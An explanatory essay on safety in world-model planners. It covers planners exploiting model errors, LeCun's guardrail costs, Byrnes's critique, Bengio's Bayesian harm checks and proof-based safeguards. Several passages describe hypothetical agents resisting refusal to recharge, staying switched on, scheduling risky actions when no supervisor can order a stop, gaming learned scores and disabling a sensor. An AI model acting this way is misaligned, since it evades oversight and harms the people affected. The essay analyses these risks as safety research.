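*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how much damage search does in published world models. In its Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach the place shown in a goal image. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round on 148 problems.

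The predicted cost fell throughout, but actual success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. The researchers also observed the planner selecting for errors in the model. In round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs and the rest was model error, but by round 20 only 44% carried over.

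Wall was one of the worst cases. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Nothing in the model's output reliably revealed the failures. On Wall, the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones barely better than chance, and the model's predicted final scene was as realistic as a real frame for all but one of the failed plans.

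The cause turned out to be a fault in the data. In the recorded images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, while the stored position labels showed it moving one. The model learned both, and its ordinary test error looked normal. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that worked only according to the labels. Tian and colleagues compared several repairs:

| Repair on the Wall task | Success of the final plan |
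| --- | --- |
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Fine-tune the world model on corrected labels | 82–85% |

The round-trip check uses a small second network to estimate the movement between two successive predicted states, and penalizes the plan if its actions don't add up to that movement. It takes little compute and works well on Wall, but on a task where the planner had rarely lost a solved problem, success fell from 67% to 52% with the check. The ensemble probably did less well because its members were trained on the same faulty labels, and disagreement between models doesn't reveal an error they share.

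Correcting the world model worked best, which supports putting safety effort there. But the company responsible for such a model would first have to know that something was wrong. Running the planner and checking its plans against reality indicated a problem, even though the test error was normal.

Frequent replanning hides much of the problem. The standard planner solved 88% of the Wall problems when the agent could act, look again and make a second plan, with each search limited to 10 rounds. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn round, but if a water company lets groundwater into its pipes, people may drink the water before the company replans the following night.

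More training data does not always fix a world model's errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) studied planners that improve a plan by following the slope of the predicted cost. These planners found plans that did well in the model but failed in the simulator. The team first ran the planner's own plans in the simulator and added the true results to the training data. Success rose from 68% to 88% on one navigation task but stayed at 80% on a second, called Wall, and at 76% on a pushing task. They then tried adversarial training, which slightly alters the recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increases the prediction error and trains the model on the altered examples. That raised success to 96% on Wall and 92% on the pushing task.

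Developers usually measure how well a world model predicts typical situations, but a model can do this well and still have a few errors of the kind that a planner's search finds. Money spent on the world model protects a planner best if it improves the model's accuracy on the plans that planners pick.

### What accuracy buys, and for whom

Better world models make better planners. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) planned movements for robot arms in two labs without any training there, though its operators supplied a series of goal images when the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. A successor uses only one image, of the finished task. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and found that models with lower prediction error planned more successfully. On a real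 arm, the 4-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 60% of attempts, lifted them in 30%, and picked and placed them in 21%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67%, 50% and 27%.

A planner can fail even when its world model predicts perfectly. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts without error. Their planner looked five steps ahead on 16 simulated robot tasks and chose the actions that brought the scene closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so perfect prediction made almost no difference at that distance. The planner failed because it scored actions by their distance to the target. To grasp an object,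 a gripper may first have to move in a way that increases that distance, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead gives that movement a poor score.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar case. A planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It did best on the distant goals when it used the least accurate of three versions of the world model.

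In these experiments a poor score only makes the robot fail, but with a different score the same planner could succeed at something harmful. The RoboJEPA planner minimizes the distance between the predicted scene and the goal image it is given. Its cost function ignores anything the image doesn't show, such as how roughly the arm handles a bystander on the way. The water company would make the same mistake if it left contamination out of its cost function. The planner would then choose the 30% cut, however accurately the model predicted the 4% risk.

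Deliberate harm is worse, because a more accurate model directly helps the attacker. Suppose a saboteur copies the water model and writes a cost function that falls as more people become ill. He compares 100 plans whose true harm varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan he picks does 1.8 standard deviations more harm than an average plan. With a perfect model, it does 2.5 standard deviations more. The optimizer's curse gave the city a little protection, because the flawed model overestimated the harm that some of his most promising plans would do.

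The Bayesian approach helps with some bad objectives. Bengio and colleagues point out that a safety instruction often has several plausible readings, and that a system can estimate the risk under each and reject a plan that is dangerous under any of them. This would help a company whose rule against "unsafe water" didn't specify which contaminants count. It would not stop the saboteur, whose instruction is clear and who has no reason to ask the model about safety.

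## Writing safety into the planner's costs

A planner avoids a harm only if the harm raises the planner's costs or breaks a limit somebody has set. LeCun puts most of his safety effort into such costs, which he calls guardrail objectives.

### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with six modules. If the agent ran a water network, perception would estimate the current state from gauge readings, and the world model would predict the states that would follow a series of valve settings. The cost module would give each state a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. The actor would search for the lowest-cost series of settings and send the first one to the valves. A short-term memory would store past states and their costs. The configurator would adjust the other modules to the task, such as cutting leakage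 one night and refilling a reservoir the next.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The intrinsic cost, IC, is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms. LeCun's examples include pain, hunger, and the discomfort of being close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool. He requires the IC to be immutable because an agent that could relearn its drives might drift towards bad behaviour.

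The trainable critic, TC, estimates the intrinsic cost that will arise later. During training it takes a past state s_τ from memory, predicts the intrinsic cost after a delay δ, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error

(IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ))².

The water company would need a critic because contaminated water can take days to make people ill, and a planner that looks one night ahead would miss the illness. The planner therefore relies on a learned estimate to account for slow harms, even though the definition of harm stays fixed.

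The configurator also weakens the guarantee. In LeCun's paper, it sets the weights on the intrinsic cost terms, and a term with a weight of zero has no effect even if its formula can't be changed. LeCun warned that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including the guardrail terms, hard to control. Engineers could lock the weights on those terms, but they would still have to build the configurator, which LeCun called the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. He left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

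### The planning problem

The slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, separate the guardrails from the task and apply them at every step of a plan. Let s_0 be the present state, a_t the action at step t, and w the weight on safety. The planner chooses the actions a_0, …, a_{T−1} that minimize

C_task(s_T) + w × [C_guard(s_1) + … + C_guard(s_T)],

where the world model predicts each state from the one before: s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).

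The task cost depends on the plan's final state, while the guardrail costs apply to every state in the plan. If the company applied its guardrail only to the final state, the planner could let the pressure fall almost to zero at 3 a.m. and restore it by dawn, after groundwater had seeped in.

When the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the planner can minimize either the average cost or the worst. For the 30% pressure cut, averaging the two theories of the city's groundwater gave a guardrail cost of 8 points. Under the more pessimistic theory alone, the cost is 15.8.

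Long tasks need several levels of planning. In LeCun's example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The upper level plans a trip to the airport and a flight, and the lower level works out how to reach the street and hail a taxi. LeCun puts guardrails on both levels, since a harmless subgoal such as "reach the airport" can still lead to reckless driving.

### Why LeCun expects this to be safer

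LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In fine-tuning, developers train a language model on examples of good answers, then rely on it to behave equally well in situations the examples didn't cover. In a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), LeCun objected that developers can prepare a model for common questions, but there will always be unusual ones they haven't prepared it for.

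In his slides, LeCun calculates that if each token, or piece of a word, has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is 37%. The argument is weak because it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that checks and revises its work can recover. LeCun acknowledged in 2026 that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, though he considers this a primitive form of search.

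He has a better argument, which is that the planner checks safety while it is choosing an action. If a valve jammed in a way that no engineer foresaw, a language model would respond according to whatever its training had taught it about similar cases. A planner would predict what each available action leads to with the valve jammed and penalize any contamination it predicted, even if nobody had demonstrated the right response. Engineers could also read the guardrail term and work out which plans it penalizes.

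In a LinkedIn post in August 2025, LeCun proposed an architecture in which an AI system can act only to achieve the goals people have set for it, and only within guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*.

His 2022 design doesn't quite meet that description, because it includes a faster mode in which a policy module goes straight from the estimated state to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent trains this module to copy plans that the slower mode found. This saves computation, which the agent needs to do because it has only one world model, which can serve only one task at a time. But in a new situation, the policy's behaviour depends on how well its training generalizes, and LeCun makes the same complaint about language models. The strong claim therefore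 holds only for actions that the agent plans.

Even then, the world model has to predict the harm, the cost function has to measure it, and the search has to find a safe plan. A planner that minimizes total cost returns the lowest-cost plan it has found, even if every plan it has found is dangerous.

### What a safety weight means

Suppose a burst water main cuts off 1,000 homes. Under plan A, a repair crew enters the trench immediately and restores water in 2 hours, with a 5% chance that a trench wall caves in and injures someone. Under plan B, the crew props up the walls first and takes 10 hours, with no risk of injury. The company penalizes each plan one point per thousand home-hours without water and w points per percentage point of injury risk.

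| Homes cut off | Total cost of plan A | Total cost of plan B | Plan B wins if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 + 5w | 10 | w > 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 20 + 5w | 100 | w > 16 |

The trench is equally dangerous in both rows. If the company had set w at 5 and tested the planner on small bursts, the planner would have propped up the walls every time, because that plan has a cost of 10, compared with 27 for leaving them unsupported. On the larger main, it would send the crew into an unsupported trench, because that plan has a cost of 45, compared with 100 for propping up the walls. An engineer who started counting home-hours in hundreds and forgot to adjust the weight would cause the same reversal.

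Some tradeoff between safety and the task is reasonable. Ten thousand homes without water for ten hours is also a serious harm, and governments routinely put a price on small risks of injury. But a fixed weight applies the same tradeoff to tasks its designers never considered, and a large enough task cost will outweigh the safety penalty, whatever the weight. The company can't solve this by choosing an enormous weight either. At w = 1,000, a predicted risk of one in 10,000 would add 10 points to plan A, and the planner would leave the 1,000 homes without water for eight more hours to avoid it.

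### What a hard limit changes

The company could instead tell the planner to minimize the task cost among plans with a predicted injury risk of at most 1%. This rules out plan A no matter how many homes are waiting.

However, the limit still relies on the world model's estimate of danger. If the model estimated the risk in the trench at 0.8%, plan A would pass and the planner would choose it. Search favours plans whose risk the model underestimates.

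A limit also gives the planner no reason to be safer than required. Under a 1% limit, it would accept a 0.9% risk of injury to save one minute. If the company allowed a 1% risk every night for a year, the chance of at least one injury would reach 97%, so it also needs a yearly limit. Sometimes no plan satisfies the limit, so the company needs a fallback, and doing nothing is a poor one when a hospital has no water. Engineers can combine the methods by setting a limit on unacceptable risks and penalizing risks below it.

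LeCun has used the language of both penalties and hard constraints. In his slides, the system minimizes a sum of objectives, which amounts to a penalty. In his LinkedIn post, systems act "subject to guardrails", and "subject to" is the phrase mathematicians use for a hard constraint. Anyone building the system would have to choose between them, because the planner may send the crew into the trench under one and not the other.

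### Robots with a safety limit

A robot can reach a state where it can no longer avoid failure, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. If it yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by the closed end, the sweets will spill whatever it does next. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a learned world model to identify such states in advance.

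They first trained a classifier ℓ to give a negative score to states in which a failure has happened, using labelled images. They then defined a second score, V, by the rule

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V(s) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. A negative V means that the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. Computing V exactly is impractical for a model that works from camera images, so the researchers trained a network to approximate it inside the world model, without causing any further accidents in reality.

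When a controller proposes an action, the system predicts the next state and, if V is too low there, replaces the action with the safest known one. This filter overrides a controller rather than adding a term to a planner's cost, but it does impose a hard limit on what a learned world model predicts, and the researchers compared it with a penalty.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The basic controller had learned the task inside the world model, with a penalty for toppling a block. The researchers also tested an older kind of filter, which blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Each version had 50 attempts:

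| Version | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With the older filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With the older filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the new filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The new filter reduced the accidents from 18 to 10 without stopping the robot from doing its job. With only 50 attempts each, luck could explain part of the difference. Nakamura and colleagues concede that tuning the penalty further might have helped, though they had already tried a range of weights. A limit can also be hard to set well. Halving the older filter's threshold prevented only three more accidents but left the robot unable to finish most of its attempts.

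LeCun's planner might do better than the penalty-only controller, which chose its actions without planning, as the fast mode of his design does. This kind of filter could work with the fast mode because it tests each action against the world model, no matter which controller proposed it.

The team then tested the filter on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of someone operating the arm to pick up the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. Without the filter, a controller that had learned a bad way of gripping the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single Skittle. The filter didn't impede a second controller that had learned a good grip.

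The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. With the classic M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. The researchers suspect that the model recognised the new bags as similar objects but had learned too little about how they move.

Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data. A water company can't collect such data by repeatedly contaminating a city, the way a laboratory can spill 150 bags of sweets. The method also currently offers no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong.

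### Byrnes's objection

Whether people are well is much harder to score than whether sweets have spilled, which anyone can see from a photograph. Steven Byrnes, who works on designing safe motivations for brain-like AI, thinks that LeCun's plan does not solve this problem. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI but objects to how little LeCun's paper says about the intrinsic cost.

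Part of Byrnes's objection concerns the drives that LeCun lists. A capable agent with a cost for an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Curiosity gives it a reason to stop people from limiting what it may explore. Byrnes argues that deleting those drives would not be enough, because ordinary goals create the same incentive. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". An agent that wants to design a better solar cell also gains from staying switched on and acquiring resources.

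A cost for harming people might outweigh these incentives, but it would be harder to write than a cost for a low battery, because no sensor directly measures whether a person is flourishing. LeCun's paper offers a few phrases, such as a low cost "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", and Byrnes sketches what an engineer might build from them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether nearby humans are joyful, whether they are praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

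The result is hard-wired, but it contains a learned judgement that can be wrong. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. Every frame would show joyful people praising the robot, with nobody in pain. He doesn't predict this particular outcome, but sees no strong reason to rule out outcomes of this kind.

He then identifies two learned parts that have to generalize beyond their training. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes both problems worse because it selects whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that enjoys films of happy people edits them until odd textures push the score far above anything real happiness would produce.

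This matters for LeCun's case against fine-tuning. With planning, developers don't have to demonstrate the right action in every situation, but if the cost is learned, they still depend on it to score new situations correctly.

### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on the post pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal representation of a scene rather than raw video. A representation that tracks people and their moods might be harder to fool with odd textures. Byrnes agreed that this could ease the problem with the frozen network, but objected that raters would have to label internal states they can't easily interpret. He also objected that if the world model keeps learning, its representation will change, while the immutable cost will still be designed for the old one.

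Suppose the water company's cost function reads contamination from one particular number inside the world model. After another year of training, that number might come to represent something else, and the guardrail would respond to the wrong quantity even though no one had changed it.

The commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the internal states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that the cost, those networks and the people in charge could keep up. The model's higher levels might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. That would make the guardrails more dependable, but a water company that lays new pipes every month would soon be planning with an outdated model.

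Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, asked why LeCun would depend on human ratings alone. He suggested that a network could first learn about body language by predicting large amounts of video, and would then need only a modest number of ratings. Byrnes replied that he had assumed engineers would do this. This pre-training makes the network more accurate on familiar scenes, but Byrnes thinks the unsolved problem lies in what to score and how the score behaves under search.

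Another suggestion was that the cost, instead of measuring visible joy, could predict how people today would judge an outcome if they had full information and nobody was manipulating them. That excludes the heroin example, since most people would reject such a future in advance. Byrnes accepted that LeCun's proposal is easy to improve in ways like this. He said he had ideas that might possibly work, but none that gave him a strong reason to expect a safe result.

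He also sees an advantage in making the world model and the critic separate structures with known functions. A researcher knows where each is stored and how it learns, and so can intervene in ways that a single large network might not allow. One commenter doubted how much a researcher can infer from the labels, since a critic may develop its own partial model of the world, and a world model may take on some of the planning.

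Byrnes's objection applies most strongly to agents that can take many kinds of action. A planner that can only adjust valves cannot edit films or obtain heroin, and its engineers can define contamination by laboratory measurements. The same planner with access to email, money and contractors could do far more to raise a badly defined score.

### Submission and empathy

LeCun was replying on LinkedIn to Geoffrey Hinton, who had told a conference that AI companies should give their models "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails and added that a system would need many simpler ones. Two of his examples, listed in The Decoder, are that a robot shouldn't run people over and shouldn't swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

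Engineers can already write rules of the simpler kind. A world model can predict a robot arm's distance from a person, its speed and whether it holds a knife. A few lines of code can then turn those predictions into a penalty or a limit. The predictions may still be wrong, as they were with the M&M's, but the rule itself is clear.

Submission is harder to define. Suppose the water company penalizes its planner 100 points for every stop order it ignores. The planner could avoid the penalty by obeying, or by scheduling risky pressure cuts for hours when nobody is in the control room to order a stop. The company would have to penalize that too, which means deciding when a convenient schedule counts as evading supervision. It would also have to decide whose orders count when two managers disagree.

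Empathy raises Byrnes's problem again. LeCun argues that evolution hard-wired parental instincts into animals, and that as a side effect humans and many other species also protect creatures that are not their young. Byrnes similarly argues that since some people are kind, some set of drives must be able to produce kindness. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are. The analogy with evolution is a reason to look for them, but LeCun's published descriptions don't include them.

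LeCun expects people to stay in charge of machines that outperform them. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss", and compared scientists who use AI to professors who supervise PhD students. In an earlier tweet quoted by Futurism, he observed that political and business leaders often have advisers smarter than they are. But those advisers already have human motives and face human penalties. An AI system would get its reasons to cooperate from its cost function, so the comparison holds only if engineers have already written the guardrails correctly.

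### What AMI Labs has said

AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties of the systems it wants to build. The company doesn't explain on its home page how it will write its guardrails, whether they will be penalties or hard limits, or how it will test them. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, said at a conference in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public.

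AMI Labs's choice of products will affect how much of Byrnes's problem it has to solve. In industrial process control, engineers can often state the dangers as temperatures, pressures and concentrations. Healthcare and wearable devices would more often require a judgement about what is good for a person. The company also says it wants to work with researchers through open publications and open source. If it releases a complete planner as open source, anyone who downloads it could delete the guardrail terms.

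## Checking each proposed action before it is released

A planner's objectives influence which action it proposes. LawZero's guardrail checks the proposal afterwards. Before the scaffold releases an answer or lets an agent act, it uses the predictor to estimate how much that answer or action would raise the chance of a specified harm, and blocks it if the increase is too large. The check works on any proposal, whatever produced it, so it could also screen the actions of an agent that another company built.

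### Releasing compared with withholding

The check uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Adding 0.01 raises the odds by about 1%, adding 0.69 doubles them, and adding 2.3 multiplies them by ten.

Let H be the harm that the designers have named, c the context available to the scaffold, and q the answer it is about to release. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold computes

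Δ = log-odds Q(H | c, do(release q)) − log-odds Q(H | c, do(withhold q))

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α.

Suppose the water company asks for advice on pressure cuts, H is contamination of the network this month, and α is 0.1. With invented predictions, the check gives these results:

| Situation | Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Δ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
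| Ordinary month | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.61 | Withhold |
| Month after a flood | 20% | 21% | 0.06 | Release |
| Newly rebuilt network | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 0.69 | Withhold |

Log-odds suit rare catastrophes. If the company instead blocked only releases that added at least 0.1 percentage points of risk, it would allow a release that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 2,000. That is a rise of 6.2 in log-odds, far over the company's log-odds threshold.

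A drawback of the scale is that it allows larger increases in risk when the risk is already high. After the flood, the advice adds one percentage point of risk, more than twice what it adds in the ordinary month, and still passes. A company that cares about the number of people who fall ill would also need an absolute limit.

The rebuilt network shows the opposite problem, because the check blocks useful advice that few people would give up over one extra chance in a billion. Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a fixed minimum to that minimum, which keeps the log-odds finite. With a minimum of one in a million, both probabilities for the rebuilt network would become one in a million, and the advice would pass.

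The comparison also assumes that withholding an action is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where withholding is unsafe need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. The water company's default might be to hold the present pressure and call an engineer, which is sensible on most nights but wrong when a main has burst.

Someone also has to choose H, the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they reply that H needn't be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and training never optimizes against it. That is a fair reply for a predictor that answers questions, but when a planner supplies the proposals, its search will favour plans that do damage H doesn't cover. Much of Byrnes's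 objection to LeCun's costs then applies here too.

### A thousand small increases

Every release can pass the check while the total risk grows. Suppose a harm starts at odds of one in a million, and each of 1,000 releases adds 0.01 to the log-odds, half of what the threshold α = 0.02 allows. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 10, from −13.8 to −3.8. The odds are then about 2 in 100, roughly 22,000 times higher than at the start. After another 500 such releases, the harm has a probability of 77%.

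Including earlier releases in the context c solves part of the problem. If one answer contained half the recipe for a poison, a predictor given that answer as context would output a large Δ for the other half, and the check would block it. But the check would still miss effects that build up slowly over many answers, because it compares releasing the next answer with withholding only that answer. The effects of the previous thousand answers are present in both cases, so they cancel in the subtraction.

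Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor using a limit, A_safe, that applies to the whole deployment. But they assume that the exact posterior would stay within this limit with the guardrail check in place, and they say that this doesn't follow from checking each release.

The company can justify the assumption by dividing A_safe among the expected releases in advance. If it allows a total rise of 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, and expects 1,000 releases whose effects add, it can set α at 0.001. The predictor would then have to detect very small differences. In Potash's consistency test, the best current language model departed from its own implied answers by 0.08 on average, which is 80 times this threshold. Some of that error would cancel when the check subtracts one answer from another, but most of it would have to cancel for the check to work.

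The scaffold could instead keep a running total and stop when the total reaches A_safe. If each release added 0.01, it would stop after 100 releases, which a service with thousands of users might reach within hours of launch. Bengio and colleagues mention such budgets, along with thresholds that change over time, but leave the details to future work. They also point out that a developer must first establish how individual effects combine. Giving the same advice a hundred times may do little more harm than giving it once, while two pieces of information that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

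### Checking against every plausible theory

The probabilities in the check are averages over theories of how the world works, so the probability of harm can be low even when one theory, possibly the true one, predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more cautious check. It compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the company acts only when even the highest estimate of the risk is acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too.

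Some experts deserve less attention than others, so the method weighs each theory by its posterior probability. Suppose the water company has three theories of what a pressure cut would do, and refuses any action with more than a 1% chance of contamination:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of contamination | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groundwater stays clear of the pipes | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
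| Groundwater enters at old joints | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Groundwater enters everywhere | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

The products sum to 0.94%, which is the average risk, so a check based on the average would allow the cut. The simpler of the two cautious rules instead uses the risk estimate from the theory with the largest product. That estimate is 5%, so the check blocks the cut.

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proved that this rule never underestimates the true risk after enough data. The proof requires the true theory to belong to a countable set of distinct theories and to have a prior probability above zero. It also requires independent observations from a fixed source, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough. A water network doesn't meet the independence condition, because each night's readings depend on the previous night's settings.

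The other rule does not assume independence. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction β of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The check then uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. With β at 5%, the rule keeps the first two theories, and the check uses a risk of 5%. With β at 0.5%, the rule keeps all three, and the check uses a risk of 40%.

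The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that β is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The argument goes as follows:

1. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability doesn't rise over time on average.
2. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, someone who could buy it like a share would have a strategy that made money on average.
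3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
4. Since β is smaller than that, the rule always keeps the true theory, and the highest risk among the theories it keeps is at least the true risk.

This result is strong because it covers every time step and every action, but β may have to be very small. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and the company wanted 95% confidence, β would have to be below one in 20 million. The prior could be far smaller. If it halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, a theory of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, starts at roughly 10^−301. A β below that would keep almost every theory that the data hadn't nearly ruled out. More data helps rule out theories that have made wrong predictions, but it can't remove one that agrees with everything observed so far and predicts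 disaster for the next action. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behaviour by a human mentor might reduce it.

They also tried the checks in a small game. An agent chooses among ten levers on a machine, each with an unknown average payoff, and the machine explodes if a single payoff exceeds a limit. The agent prefers levers that it expects to have high payoffs, so pursuing its goal makes an explosion more likely, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

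With β close to 0, the check rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With β close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At moderate values of β, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over the ordinary average in this game. It performed about as well, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The average needs a strict limit on the risk allowed per action, since it prevented all deaths when the limit was low but allowed many when it was higher.

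For comparison, one check used the true theory, so its predictions were perfect. The agent still died often when the check allowed a 10% risk per pull, because small risks accumulate. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%.

The cautious rule seems more useful against tampering. Suppose the company's contamination data come from a laboratory sensor. The theories "H is contamination" and "H is a contamination reading from the sensor" fit these data equally well as long as the sensor works. Disabling the sensor would cause no harm under the second theory. With a small enough β, the rule keeps both theories, and if tampering itself is a harm under the first, the check can block the planner's first attempt to disable the sensor.

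All of this assumes exact posteriors. A neural network would have to estimate them, then search for the most alarming plausible theory each time an agent proposed an action. Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimate. The optimizer's curse suggests that a planner can find such loopholes even when it isn't searching for them.

### Proving safety in advance

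Another approach is to prove, before switching a system on, that it will stay safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such methods, each with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

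Suppose the water company specifies that the pressure must never fall below 2 bar. According to its world model, no valve command can lower the pressure by more than 0.3 bar in a minute, and opening the valve fully never lowers it. Engineers place a simple controller between the planner and the valve. The controller reads the pressure once a minute, and if the pressure is below 2.3 bar, it overrides the planner and opens the valve fully.

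If the pressure is at least 2.3 bar at one reading, it can't be below 2 bar a minute later. If it is between 2 and 2.3 bar, the controller opens the valve and the pressure doesn't fall. So if the pressure starts at 2 bar or more, it never drops below 2 bar. This proof covers every sequence of commands the planner could propose, over any number of nights, so it also rules out a drop that accumulates gradually.

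An action that passes the check can still fail in the world. A burst main could lower the pressure by a full bar in seconds, which the world model assumes can't happen. Or 2 bar may be too little to keep groundwater out at some old joint, in which case the company has only proved that the pressure will stay above a limit that is too low. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can.

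One argument for preferring proofs is that tests can miss flaws that users soon find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Another argument comes from the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade after developing better theory.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple designed. The plan in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Much of that plan has changed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped funding specialised machine-learning research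 because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the needed abilities.

The programme then moved its £18 million for machine learning into tools that AI agents can use to write specifications and proofs. A gatekeeper protects only the people who agree to use it, and in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to the thesis, the original plan had also relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had disproved this.

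The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in 2027. ARIA is offering £20 million to three to six teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which other experts will try to break. Ammann still lists water operations as a possible later application.

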